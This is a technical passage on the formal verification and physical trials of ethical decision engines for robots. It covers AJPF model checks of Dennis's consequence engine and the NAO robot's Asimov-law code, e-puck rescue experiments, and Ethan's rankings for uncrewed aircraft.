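Dennis and colleagues' conclusion is nevertheless correct for the engine as they define it. With yes-or-no outcomes, the human total is 0 for a safe person, 4 for a collision, 10 for a fall and 14 for both. Ordering outcomes by these totals gives the same result as a lexicographic comparison that puts the fall first. The same is true of the robot's totals, which the engine compares only when the human totals tie. The engine therefore ranks the person's fall as the worst harm, followed by the person's collision, the robot's fall and the robot's collision.

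This argument applies only to the definition, and the Java code could still contain an error. Comparing the code's answer with a reference ranking in all 65,536 cases would show whether the code implements the intended ranking within these bounds, and it would reject every engine in the table. An engine that breaks one of the properties cannot have the intended ranking, but the properties do not determine the whole ranking.

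The two printed properties also mention only *a*₁ as the selected action. An engine that always added *a*₄ to its answer could satisfy every property about *a*₁ and still be wrong in 47,040 cases. After the first successful run, Dennis wrote in the Verifiable Autonomy project's notebook that she still had to check three more properties and "possibly" the equivalents for actions 2 to 4. Those equivalents are probably unnecessary for this engine, because the filters calculate each action's total the same way wherever it appears in the list.

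Longer lists of actions need a similar argument. In the grid, the robot could move to any of the 25 squares, and 25 actions with four harms give 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, too many for any computer to test. But each action's totals depend only on its own outcomes, so adding more actions cannot change which of two actions the engine prefers. If this reading of the code is correct, the result for four actions extends to 25.

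### Three collisions against one fall

The verification environment reports only whether there is a human collision, not how many there are. But when several people are involved, the engine adds up their scores. In the three-person rescue from the first section, three collisions total 12 and one fall totals 10, so the robot lets the person fall, which reverses the ranking that the check appeared to confirm.

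Dennis introduced summing on 1 October, when she abandoned the worst-outcome scoring. She wrote in the Verifiable Autonomy project's notebook that if the robot can save only one of two people, it should at least save one. Under the old scoring, one fall and two falls both scored 10, so the engine ranked them equally. With summing, the simulated robot no longer let both people fall.

It is less clear whether anyone intended several collisions to outweigh a fall. Dennis and colleagues justify the sum in two ways: a single actor may suffer several bad outcomes, and the robot should harm as few people as possible. Neither reason requires that several collisions outweigh a fall. The second also conflicts with the engine's choices, because the engine bumps into two people (a total of 8) rather than let one fall (10). Dennis and colleagues also describe their language as setting priorities "first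 over individuals and then over outcomes", which sounds like a strict order in which no number of collisions outweighs a fall.

The question most likely never came up. Their grid contained only two people, so the scores of 10 and 4 meet the condition in the previous section and the sum agrees with the strict order. The condition first fails with three people.

In the isolated check, any two positive scores produce the same 65,536 answers, as long as the fall scores more than the collision. A programmer could therefore raise the collision score from 4 to 9 and the engine would still pass, although two collisions would now total 18 and outweigh a fall.

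A smaller check with different bounds would have revealed the problem. Suppose there are only two actions, and each can lead to zero to three human falls, zero to three human collisions, and the two yes-or-no outcomes for the robot. Each action then has 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 possible rows, and two actions give 4,096 combinations. That is a sixteenth of the original number, and checking them would take less than eight minutes at the pace of Dennis's first run. The engine violates the strict order in 96 of these cases, and in each of them three extra collisions outweigh one fall. The designer could then decide whether to change the engine or to accept this trade-off and write it into the specification.

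A designer who wants the strict order can again fix this by comparing the number of falls first and the number of collisions only after a tie. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) built a small engine in C that works similarly. Each ethical property has a priority level. The engine counts the properties that an action violates at each level and compares these counts from the highest level down, so no number of lower-level violations can outweigh one at a higher level. With falls placed above collisions, such an engine would bump into the three people.

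However, the engine counts violated properties, not the people affected. Bumping into one person and bumping into three both violate "avoid collisions", so the engine treats them the same. Dennis's original problem would return, because the engine would also treat one fall and two falls the same. To avoid this, a designer would need a separate property for each person or a count of the people affected.

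The same engine shows that a program's priority numbers may not give its actual ranking. In Drechsler and Plump's example, protection of life has the highest number, 100. Non-discrimination has 80, but they also mark it as a strict rule, and the engine compares strict rules before any numbers. If one action discriminates and the other endangers a life, the engine selects the one that endangers a life. Drechsler and Plump state that strict rules come before all others, and they present the list only as an illustration, but a designer who copied it and read only the numbers would expect the opposite choice. Comparing the engine's choices with a reference ranking based on those numbers would reveal the difference.

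### The code the check covers

AJPF runs Java programs, but Winfield's engine was written in Python. Dennis wrote a new engine, and the check applies to hers. It was already running when she annotated Winfield's code on 2 October to understand broadly how his engine worked.

The two engines differ in more than their programming language. Dennis and Fisher later described the rewrite as converting measurement-based scores into logical reasoning about outcomes. The robots' engine measured how close the people and the robot came to danger and combined these measurements in a weighted sum, whereas Dennis's engine received yes-or-no outcomes and filtered them. Dennis and colleagues acknowledged that their engine was closer to Winfield's abstract description than to the program on his robots, and noted that suitable weights in the sum could reproduce the filtering.

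The Java check cannot show whether the weights on the robots were suitable. As the previous section explained, on a continuous scale no weights can rule out a wrong choice when two actions are almost equally dangerous to the person. To apply the result to the robots, someone would have to show that such near-ties never arise or do no harm, or else run both engines on the same situations and compare their choices.

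Later papers do not always mention the rewriting. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025) accurately describes the work as a new implementation of a version of Winfield's case study. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) mentions only verification techniques for the ethical decision-making "of such governors", which a reader could take to mean that the robots' own software had been verified. Dennis and colleagues, when announcing their paper, called the work "only preliminary" and the scenario in which they had proved correct selection "very abstract".

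They also planned to connect their engine to physical robots through the Robot Operating System, which is widely used software for controlling robots. If a robot ran the Java engine itself, the result would apply directly to the comparison step, within the bounds of the check.

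## Model checking the robot's own decision code: Asimov's laws on a humanoid robot

Dennis's 2014 check covered a Java engine that no robot ran. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues wrote Python decision code that ran on a NAO, a small humanoid robot. They translated this code automatically into a form that AJPF can run, and checked that the robot's choices follow Asimov's three laws. They believe this made the NAO the first formally verified ethical robot, though they limit the claim in a footnote to a simple laboratory scenario.

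Two earlier difficulties shaped the design. First, the robots' previous software combined all its measurements into a single score, and arbitrary numbers give a model checker far too many cases, possibly infinitely many. Second, when researchers converted the 2014 grid scenario into a model for another checker, PRISM, the model produced very different probabilities from those found in experiments. Bremner and colleagues concluded that it is hard to extract an accurate model from decision code tightly embedded in a larger Python program, so they wrote the new code to be easier to translate into a model.

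### How the robot compares tasks

In the laboratory, one NAO stands in for a human and may walk towards a dangerous object, while a second NAO decides where to go. Its options, called tasks, are places to walk to, and a simulator predicts the outcome of each. If every task would leave the human too close to danger, a planner adds three points on the human's path where the robot could block the way.

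The decision code compares two tasks at a time and moves to the next criterion only after a tie:

1. The human's distance from danger (First Law): farther is better.
2. The robot's distance from the place a human ordered it to go, called its objective (Second Law): closer is better.
3. The robot's distance from danger (Third Law): farther is better.
4. If the human is close to danger, a shorter walk is better, because the robot may fall over while walking. Otherwise a longer wait at the meeting point is better, because it allows for errors in the predicted arrival times.

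The first three criteria have cut-offs. In most trials, these were 1.5 metres for both distances from danger and 0.5 metres for the distance from the objective. Two tasks that both meet a cut-off count as equal on that criterion. If only one meets it, that task ranks higher. If neither does, the task with the better distance ranks higher, however small the difference.

Suppose the human is walking towards a dangerous object and has ordered the robot to go to the same object. The distances below are invented for illustration.

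| Task | Human to danger | Robot to objective | Robot to danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the object | 0.8 m | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |
| Intercept early | 1.9 m | 1.8 m | 1.8 m |
| Intercept late | 1.6 m | 1.2 m | 1.2 m |

Both interceptions keep the human more than 1.5 metres from danger, so they tie on the first criterion and rank above going to the object. Neither brings the robot within 0.5 metres of its objective, so the code picks the one that brings it closer, which is the late interception. If the robot had no order to follow, the code would skip the second criterion and pick the early interception, because that keeps the robot out of danger.

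These cut-offs avoid the circular preferences described earlier, which arise when an engine ignores small gaps between two scores. The code instead compares each distance with a fixed limit, and all tasks that meet it rank equally, ahead of the rest. Small differences still matter among tasks that miss the limit, so the robot will disobey an order if doing so keeps the human 1.41 metres from danger instead of 1.40.

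### From Python to Java

Bremner and colleagues wrote a Python library for BDI agents to make the code translatable. The agent stores its beliefs in a Python dictionary, and each of its rules has one function that tests whether the rule applies and another that carries it out. The agent has two rules for choosing a task, one for when it believes the human is close to danger and one for when it does not. Each rule looks for a task that is better than every other task and records it as the current task.

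A parser turns these rules into Java data structures that AJPF can run. It rejects loops and if-statements in the code that carries out a rule, and it requires a comparison function to be a series of nested if-statements.

The parser does not translate the calculations inside those if-statements. The Python program uses the predicted distances and the cut-off to calculate which of two tasks keeps the human farther from danger. In the Java version, the verification environment can return any of three results (the first task is better, the second is better, or they tie), and AJPF explores all of them.

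### Why a third task is so expensive

For each pair of tasks, the three criteria with cut-offs have three possible results each. Walking distance and waiting time have only two each, because Bremner and colleagues assumed that the two tasks never tie on either. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 possible sets of results. The agent may or may not believe that the human is close to danger, which doubles the number to 216.

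Three tasks form three pairs. If the comparisons vary independently, there are 2 × 108³ = 2,519,424 combinations, and a fourth task would raise the number to about 3 trillion. (Counts here without a named source follow from the definitions above.) This number grows faster than in the 2014 check because the environment supplies results for pairs of tasks instead of outcomes for single tasks, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of tasks.

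Bremner and colleagues checked one property for each law, on an iMac with 8 GB of memory:

- First Law: if the agent chooses task 1, task 2 is not better for the human.
- Second Law: if the agent chooses task 1 although task 2 brings the robot closer to its objective, task 1 is better for the human.
- Third Law: if the agent chooses task 1 although task 2 is safer for the robot, task 1 is better for the human or brings the robot closer to its objective.

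(This is what their prose describes; the printed formulas contain slips, covered in a later section.)

| Check | First Law | Second Law | Third Law | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks | 43 s | 48 s | 52 s | 1,192 |
| Three tasks, unconstrained | not finished | not finished | not finished | unknown |
| Three tasks, constrained | 64 h 10 min | 72 h 33 min | 76 h 19 min | 1,708,076 |

The researchers stopped the unconstrained check of three tasks after a week because the model had grown too large. In the constrained check, AJPF had to explore about 1,400 times as many states for three tasks as for two, and it took over 5,000 times as long.

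These properties specify the ranking more precisely than the 2014 properties, which missed wrong choices between actions that shared a grave harm. If two tasks are equally dangerous to the human, the second property rules out choosing the one farther from the objective. If they are also equally far from the objective, the third property rules out choosing the one more dangerous to the robot.

No property covers the fourth criterion. An agent that swapped its two rules, preferring a short walk when the human is far from danger and a long wait when the human is close, would satisfy all three properties. With two tasks, this agent would choose wrongly in 4 of the 216 combinations. As in 2014, the printed properties cover only the choice of the first option, but Bremner and colleagues note that engineers can write similar properties for other pairs.

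They considered three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three. But these join the tasks the controller has already proposed, and in the trials the robot sometimes compared five. Five tasks form ten pairs, which gives far too many combinations to check. As with the 2014 engine, the result still extends to longer lists if the code handles every pair in the same way. If every pair has a winner and no three tasks beat one another in a circle, one task beats all the others.

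### Comparisons that run in circles

A fourth property requires the agent to eventually choose a task, so that it can't pass by choosing nothing. With three tasks and an unconstrained environment, AJPF quickly found a counterexample.

The environment could return results that no real set of distances would produce. For example, task 1 could be better for the human than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1. No task then beats both of the others, so neither rule applies and the agent chooses nothing. If all the results vary independently, this happens in a quarter of the combinations, or 629,856 cases.

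Bremner and colleagues then built a constrained environment with two assumptions. The first is that each single comparison is transitive, so if task 1 beats task 2 and task 2 beats task 3, then task 1 beats task 3. The second is that the overall comparison, which applies the criteria in order, is also transitive and never ranks two tasks above each other.

The first assumption alone does not prevent circles. Suppose task 1 is better for the human than task 2, and task 3 ties with both. On distance from the objective, task 2 beats task 3 and task 3 beats task 1. Both comparisons are transitive, but overall task 1 beats task 2, task 2 beats task 3, and task 3 beats task 1. With only the first assumption, about 6% of the remaining combinations would still contain a circle.

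With both assumptions, AJPF confirmed the fourth property in about three days and could also finish checking the other three. The assumptions leave about 460,000 combinations, less than a fifth of the original number. At the same pace, the unconstrained check would have taken about two weeks if the computer had had enough memory.

A tighter environment could have made the check much shorter. With cut-offs, tasks can tie only if each of them meets the limit, so 10 of the 27 sets of results for three tasks can occur on each criterion. This leaves 72,000 combinations, which AJPF might have checked in about ten hours per property. The tighter environment would also have made the second assumption unnecessary, because circles like the one above cannot arise when ties come from a fixed limit.

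### Are the assumptions true?

In a supplement, Bremner and colleagues give informal proofs that the real comparisons meet both assumptions. Comparisons of distance and time are transitive, and the overall comparison is too, given an extra condition that if two tasks tie and a third beats one of them, it also beats the other. They state only this condition, but the proof also needs the reverse, that if one of two tied tasks beats a third, so does the other. The cut-offs guarantee this as well.

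The proofs also assume that no two tasks have the same distance or time. If two tasks tie on the first three criteria and also have the same waiting time, neither ranks above the other, and the agent may choose nothing. Even the unconstrained environment never returned a tie for walking distance or waiting time. Allowing such ties would have raised the number of combinations for two tasks from 216 to 486. Bremner and colleagues left changing the program to remove this assumption for future work.

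Another safeguard is to test the assumptions while the robot is operating. Bremner and colleagues point to a method in which an engineer writes the assumptions down once, and software turns them into both the verification environment and a runtime monitor. The monitor checks events against the assumptions and can react if one fails, because the verification did not cover that situation. Bremner and colleagues do not report using such a monitor on this robot.

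Luckcuck describes a similar arrangement for an autonomous vehicle. Its developers used a model checker to verify that the vehicle in their model always keeps a safe distance. On the road, a monitor checks for departures from the model, such as another vehicle being too close, and makes the vehicle stop safely if it finds one. A monitor uses extra memory and processing time, but it would probably need little of either on the NAO, because the robot reconsiders its choice only about once a second and five tasks give at most 50 comparison results.

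### Faults outside the check

Neither the proofs nor a monitor of these assumptions would detect a wrong cut-off. Suppose a programmer types 0.15 metres instead of 1.5 as the cut-off for the human's distance from danger. All three tasks in the table above would then count as equally safe for the human. Going to the object ranks highest on the second criterion, so the robot would obey the order and the human would walk to within 0.8 metres of the danger. Bremner and colleagues counted any distance under 1 metre as an encounter with danger.

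AJPF would give the same results as before, because it never runs the code that contains the cut-off. A monitor would find nothing wrong either, since the comparisons remain transitive. Neither would detect the error if the programmer reversed the distance measure, so that the robot preferred the human to be closer to danger. The check shows that the agent combines the results of its comparisons in the right order, but not that the comparisons are correct.

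An engineer could look for such faults by running the Python comparison functions on chosen distances, especially those just above and below each cut-off. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes a more formal approach, in which a tool checks a large program one function at a time and replaces some of the functions that each one calls with stand-ins that satisfy a written contract. The result applies to the real program only if, among other conditions, the real functions also satisfy their contracts. In the NAO's case, the verification environment acts as a stand-in for the distance comparisons. The proofs cover transitivity, but the contract would also have to require each function to rank the right task higher.

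The translation could also introduce errors. Python has no official formal definition of how its programs behave, so Bremner and colleagues based their Java version on their own description of the agent's reasoning cycle. If the parser mistranslated a condition, AJPF would check a different program from the one on the robot. The automatic parser is still clearly better than rewriting the engine by hand, as Dennis did in 2014, because a programmer can change the Python rules and rerun the parser without writing a new model.

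AJPF is slow partly because it is built to run real programs, which takes more time and memory than exploring a simplified model. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that they used this slower method without its usual benefit, because AJPF ran a translation of the robot's code instead of the code itself. They recommend building a model checker for Python, or adapting AJPF to Jython, a version of Python that runs on Java. Either would remove the need to trust the translation. To detect a wrong cut-off, such a tool would also have to run the distance calculations and check a property that includes distances.

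Even a complete check would not settle which ranking the robot should use. Dennis and Fisher later wrote that the 2019 work had not validated whether the preferences it used matched those of the people concerned. Those people might object, for example, that anyone can order this robot into danger.

### Agents written for the checker

Another way to avoid translation is to write the agent in a language that AJPF can run directly. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (June 2026) recommends this for agents in Gwendolen, a BDI language. It points out that AJPF then checks the code the agent will use in operation, and that checking it beforehand does not slow the agent down.

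Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, used such an agent on a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. The agent's only plan is to stop the robot if it believes an obstacle is too close, and then record the belief that the robot has stopped. They used AJPF to verify that whenever the agent believes an obstacle is too close, it eventually believes that the robot has stopped.

Part of the gap between model and code remains. The 5-centimetre limit for "too close" is set in the Java code that connects the agent to its sensors. The verification environment replaces that code, so this check would not catch a wrong limit either. A separate Python program passes the stop signal to the wheels. Benjumea and colleagues modelled its logic by hand in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof tool, and proved the model correct, but the proof applies to the Python program only if the model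 matches it.

The printed part of the verification environment selects at random whether the agent receives the belief that the robot has stopped, but it never supplies the belief that an obstacle is too close. Unless other code supplies it, the property holds trivially, because the situation it describes never occurs. Engineers can guard against this by also using the model checker to find a run in which the agent believes that an obstacle is too close.

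### What such a check costs now

Other model checkers can be much faster than AJPF. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) cites an earlier comparison in which AJPF took nine hours to verify a property that SPIN verified in 65 seconds using a separate model. The paper also notes that AJPF explores all the states again for each property. The three constrained checks of the NAO's code therefore took 213 hours in total, almost nine days.

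Yang and Holvoet generate a model once and pass it to a fast checker. Their agents, written in a language called vGOAL, control three warehouse robots. In their largest reported case, with 45,743 states, generating the model took almost seven hours and checking two properties took 24 minutes. Building the model therefore takes most of the time, but later checks can reuse it. They also proved that their method produces a model equivalent to the vGOAL program, which Bremner and colleagues could not do because they lacked a formal definition of Python. The proof covers the method, so an error in the software that implements it could still produce a wrong model.

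*Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a tool that translates Python programs into models for a symbolic checker, which represents many states at once instead of listing them. One of the tool's two methods slowed down sharply as the number of events in a program grew. Because the tool relies on translation and handles only programs written in a particular style, it is not the general Python model checker that Bremner and colleagues recommended.

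Some studies from 2026 report much faster checks, but of simpler objects. *TraceFix* (2026) checked models of the rules by which several AI agents coordinate their work. The largest model had 7.7 million states, more than four times as many as the NAO model, and every check finished in under a minute. But the models left out the agents' own decisions. *Agentproof* (2026) reports checking a diagram of 5,000 workflow steps in about a tenth of a second, but it checks how the steps connect and would miss a wrong ranking inside one of them.

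*FM-Agent* (2026) handles larger systems by using language models to reason about their code. Its analysis took about two days and 3.4 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process). The method is not sound, meaning that it can pass an incorrect program. It may find faults in a decision engine, but a pass would not prove that the ranking is correct.

None of these studies repeats the NAO check, so they do not show how long it would take today. For this robot, a simple test program would probably be enough. It could run the original Python rules on all 2,519,424 combinations, with the comparison results as free inputs, and compare each choice with a reference ranking. At a modest 10,000 runs a second, this would take about four minutes, and the rules would not need translating. The program would miss faults that build up over several reasoning cycles, such as an old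 choice that stays in the agent's beliefs, unless it also varied those stored beliefs. AJPF can follow an agent through many cycles, which matters more for agents with goals and plans than for one that only picks the best task from a list. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2019) archived the verification files under the paper's title, so other researchers can compare the two methods.

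## What robot trials and simulations show that the checks do not

A robot can pass an exhaustive check of how it ranks harms and still fail to prevent the one it ranks worst. Bremner and colleagues accept that in an unpredictable world no check can show that an agent always does the right thing, only that it acts for the right reasons. Engineers have to run the robot in a laboratory or a simulation to find out what happens to the people nearby.

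### One person in danger, then two

Winfield, Blum and Liu (*Towards an ethical robot*, 2014) used small wheeled robots called e-pucks in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The arena had a virtual hole, a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. A laptop ran the consequence engine for one robot, A, which had the hole's position. Two other robots, H and H2, stood in for humans. They drove straight ahead, could not sense the hole, and swerved to avoid anything in their way, so A could rescue one by driving into its path.

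Every half second, the laptop simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible moves by A. In ten seconds, H could travel 0.7 metres and A up to 1 metre. The simulation assumed that H would keep its current speed and heading. Real e-pucks do not drive in perfectly straight lines, but each new simulation started from the robots' latest positions, so the error shrank as A approached.

With no other robot present, A avoided the hole in every run. With H present, A diverted it every time. Winfield and colleagues do not report how many runs these two trials had. In the third trial, they added H2 at the same distance from the hole as H and made 33 runs. Winfield's Robohub article *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) reports that A rescued both robots in 3 runs, one in 16 and neither in 14. A therefore rescued both in about 9% of runs and at least one in about 58%. The 95%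 confidence interval for the 58% is wide, from about 41% to 73% (calculated here), because there were so few runs.

A had enough time to rescue one of the two robots. In videos of the failed runs, Winfield saw it "dither". It started towards one robot, detected danger to the other, turned, and lost the time it needed to reach either. The successes depended partly on luck, because starting positions and times varied slightly. Sometimes the engine detected danger to one robot first, and A set off without hesitating. In three runs, A rescued the first robot early enough to reach the other as well.

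### How a correct ranking can lose both

The dithering may come partly from how the e-puck software scored moves, though it might look like a ranking error because two falls are worse than one. The software rewarded moves that brought A closer to a robot in danger, and it added the rewards when two were in danger. Winfield and colleagues give no formula for this reward. If it fell in proportion to distance, every point on the line between H and H2 would get the same total, because each centimetre closer to one is a centimetre farther from the other. Tiny changes in position would then decide which way A turned.

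An engine with a strict ranking, such as the one Dennis checked, can also leave the robot switching back and forth. If two moves would each save one person, the engine correctly returns both and the controller picks one. Half a second later, the controller may pick the other. As long as the predictions are accurate, the switching does no harm, because the engine rejects a change of direction once it would prevent the rescue.

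Suppose, however, that both people will fall after 6 seconds, and that A needs 5 seconds to reach either of them but the simulator predicts 4. A therefore has one second to spare, but the engine calculates that it has two. If A turns back and forth near its starting point for a second and a half, it can no longer save anyone, although every choice followed the ranking.

A programmer could make the robot keep to its first choice unless another action becomes clearly better. But the engine would then have to store that choice, and an exhaustive check would have to cover every possible stored value. For Dennis's four actions, the stored choice could be any of the four or none, which multiplies the 65,536 combinations by five. At the speed of her first check, checking them all would take almost ten hours per property.

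Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between H and H2, because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a good reason not to favour one person over the other, but it doesn't justify letting the robot keep switching between them, since a robot that chose at random and kept to its choice would favour neither.

The trials also did not measure harm to people. In Winfield (2025), *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, the score of 4 for a "collision" stands for ordinary obstacle avoidance, with no contact. A rescue therefore means that one wheeled robot made another swerve. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) advises against presenting measurements such as force or displacement as direct evidence about human injury, and the same caution applies here.

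### Losing someone on a grid

The robot can lose a human in another way on the 5×5 grid where Dennis first ran her Java engine. The hole is in the centre, and the robot and two humans start in a column along one side. At each step, the robot can move in a straight line to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to confirm that the robot always reaches its target, but they could not prove that no human ever falls into the hole. In some situations the hole lies between the robot and human 2, so the robot would fall in before reaching the human. The robot's first move puts it in this position because the engine can detect danger only after a human has moved. At first all the safe moves rank equally, so the controller picks the safe square nearest the target, in a far corner. If human 2 then steps towards the hole, the robot is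 on the opposite side of it.

The ranking is correct at both steps. The first move harms nobody, and by the second step no available move can save human 2. The engine simulates only one action at a time, so it cannot predict that a harmless move will leave it with no good moves.

Dennis and colleagues then proved a weaker property, that if the robot believes a human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to them, that human does not fall. They were surprised that this held for both humans, because they expected that the robot would sometimes have to choose between them. It held only because the hole blocked the path to human 2 whenever both humans moved at once. A different rule for choosing among equally good squares could have made the property false without changing the ranking.

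To find out how often the robot fails, they exported the model to PRISM, which calculates probabilities. They report that human 1 never falls and that human 2 falls with probability 0.71875. The second figure appears to be wrong. According to the output in the Verifiable Autonomy project's notebook, 0.71875 is the probability that human 2 is never in the hole, so human 2 would fall with probability 0.28125, or 9 times in 32. The lower figure also fits Dennis's note that the problem arises when human 2 moves on the first step, which happens half the time. The result for human 1 is the probability of a fall, so a reader could easily assume that the result for human 2 is too.

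The notebook also has results from before Dennis made the engine add up harms. Human 1 then fell with probability 0.125, and both humans fell with probability 0.0625. After the change, both probabilities were zero, and the probability that human 2 fell was the same as before. As an earlier section showed, the older engine would have passed the isolated check on all four properties, so the simulation was better at revealing this fault.

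### Why the grid and the e-pucks disagree

| Test | At least one human safe | Both safe |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, from the notebook's output | 100% | 72% |
| Grid, as Dennis and colleagues report it | 100% | 28% |
| E-pucks, 33 runs | 58% | 9% |

On either reading, the humans do better on the grid. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crude environment, in which the robot can reach any square in one step. That robot cannot fail a rescue by dithering on the way, as the e-puck did. The humans on the grid also move at random, and one who stays put counts as safe, whereas both e-pucks playing humans drove steadily towards the hole in every run. The grid's probabilities therefore do not predict how often the e-puck would succeed.

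### Five trials with humanoid robots

Bremner and colleagues tested their NAO robot in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with one dangerous object and one safe one. Four cameras tracked the robot and a second NAO that played the human. The first four trials recreated experiments by Vanderelst and Winfield (2017).

| Trial | Robot's objective | Human's behaviour | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | dangerous object, no order | stood still | went to the safe object |
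| Obedience | dangerous object, by order | stood still | went to the dangerous object |
| Save human | safe object, no order | walked towards danger | stopped the human, then went to the safe object |
| Save human and obey | dangerous object, by order | walked towards danger | stopped the human, then went to the dangerous object |
| Save human, extra rules | safe object, no order | walked towards danger | stopped the human closer to danger, then went to the safe object |

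The "extra rules" are the fourth criterion from the previous section, which compares waiting times or walking distances. Bremner and colleagues describe one run of each trial and call it representative of several. They give no success rates to compare with the e-puck's 58%.

These runs show the robot coping with prediction errors. In the third trial, the simulator's predicted walking times were wrong, so the robot approached the human from the side instead of head-on. But the robot reconsidered its choice about once a second, moved its target point as the errors became apparent, and still stopped the human in time.

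This may work less well with people. The NAO standing in for the human moved only about 2 centimetres in the second between decisions, while a person walking at an ordinary pace would cover 1.4 metres. The NAO also behaved as the simulator assumed, heading for an object and stopping when the other robot came within half a metre, whereas a person might walk around the robot. The trials therefore tested errors in timing, but not errors in predicting what people will do.

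The simulator also treats a human who stands still as having no goal and therefore as safe. After each rescue, the robot went on to its own objective. If the rescued person then started walking towards the danger again, the robot would have to come back, possibly from the other side of the arena.

### What a cut-off changes

In the first four trials, the 1.5-metre cut-off for the human's distance from danger left a half-metre margin for prediction errors before the human encountered danger. At 2 centimetres a second, the human would take 25 seconds to cross it, so the robot could arrive quite late and still prevent that.

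The last trial used a lower cut-off of 1 metre for both robots' distances from danger, and only the nearest half metre counted as dangerous. The margin was still half a metre, but the robot chose a different place to intercept the human. With the original cut-offs, two interception points kept the human far enough away, but both put the robot within 1.5 metres of danger. The robot took the point farther from danger, without using the fourth criterion. With the lower cut-offs, the two points tied on safety, so the robot used the fourth criterion and chose the later point, which gave it longer to wait for the human.

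As a result, the robot stopped the human much closer to the dangerous object. AJPF could not have revealed this, because it does not run the code that contains the cut-offs. The robot also met the human directly on its path, which Bremner and colleagues attribute to the waiting time and frequent replanning. They report only one run, which is weak evidence for that explanation.

The trials also used a slightly different setup from the check. AJPF checked the agent with a human order and the fourth criterion switched on, but no trial combined the two. Two trials included an order, and another used the criterion. Neither the trials nor the checked properties covered the rule for preferring a shorter walk when the human is close to danger.

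### Combining a check with a trial

The NAO check covers every prediction the simulator could make, but it does not test whether those predictions are correct. Real prediction errors do occur in the trials, which cover only a few arrangements of robots and hazards.

An engine with four actions and four harms relies on 16 yes-or-no predictions, one for each pairing of action and harm. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 15% of decisions will involve at least one wrong prediction. Many of these errors will not change the engine's choice, but some will, even if its ranking of harms is perfect.

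When a trial goes wrong, an engineer can use a log to check whether the ranking was at fault. The NAO records its candidate tasks, their predicted distances, the results of the comparisons and its choice, along with the robots' tracked positions. The engineer can first compare the logged choice with a reference ranking. If they agree, the engineer can compare the predicted distances with the actual ones. If the predictions were also accurate, the engineer can look for dithering, or for a good task that the planner never proposed. The e-puck's failures would have been easier to explain with such a log than from video alone.

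### Trials since 2025

Winfield wrote in 2025 that no ethical robots were in real-world use yet and that he did not expect any for some years. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026), a paper on robot arms, finds that nobody has yet fully combined learned ethical judgements with formally verifiable rules in real-time control.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to pairing formal rules with measured behaviour. Its software monitors a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients with diet and exercise, and intervenes to make the robot follow nine rules. Each rule has a default response and an ordered list of exceptions, so the order applies to responses rather than harms. The researchers evaluated the software in simulation and built a proof of concept on a real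 robot. They report that the software kept the robot to the rules with negligible delay.

Following the rules does not always prevent harm. One rule covers a patient who stops exercising. If the patient has done too few repetitions, the robot first encourages them to continue, and only then can a physical problem lead it to suspend the session and alert a nurse. A robot following this rule would therefore start by encouraging a patient who had stopped because of pain. De Sanctis and colleagues leave severe physical problems to the robot's other software, outside these rules.

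## Checking rankings that change with the situation

Only the last criterion in the NAO's ranking depends on how close the human is to danger. In some other systems, the whole ranking depends on the situation. An engineer then has to check each ranking, the conditions under which it applies, and what the machine does when several conditions hold at once.

A single fixed ranking of harms can fail for two reasons. First, the same movement can be dangerous in one situation and harmless in another. An uncrewed aircraft that moves ten metres to the left may hit someone if it is on the ground, but probably won't if it is in the air. Second, the same outcome can matter more at some times than at others. A dark living room is a nuisance in the evening, but not at night when everyone is asleep.

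### A ranking for each phase of flight

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built a prototype BDI language called Ethan for uncrewed aircraft. They start from four general concerns, listed from gravest to least grave: harm to people, animals, the aircraft and property. For each phase of flight, such as taxiing or landing, the designers list the concrete outcomes that would violate a concern and rank each one. A higher number means a graver outcome, and outcomes may share a rank.

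Ethan uses these rankings only as a fallback. Normally the aircraft follows plans that engineers have verified against the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules for pilots. If no such plan applies, or the agent has tried one and it failed, the agent requests new plans from a separate planner, which labels each with the concerns it might violate.

The agent favours plans that violate the fewest concerns "both in number and in gravity", but gravity comes first. Like Drechsler and Plump's engine, it compares the number of violations rank by rank, from the gravest down. (This condenses a two-part definition and corrects a misprinted symbol in it.)

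In one example, the aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the ground to the right. The planner offers three routes:

| Route | Concerns at risk | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | own aircraft, runway lights | 1, 2 |
| Turn right | own aircraft, person | 1, 3 |
| Continue straight on | manned aircraft | 4 |

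Only the third route violates a concern of rank 4, so it loses to both turns. The right turn then loses at rank 3, and the aircraft turns left. A rule that simply counted violations would have sent it straight on, because that route violates one concern and the others violate two. The label for the right turn leaves out the runway lights, although they stand on both sides, but adding them would not change the choice. (The printed program lists the four ranks in reverse, an error that a later section covers.)

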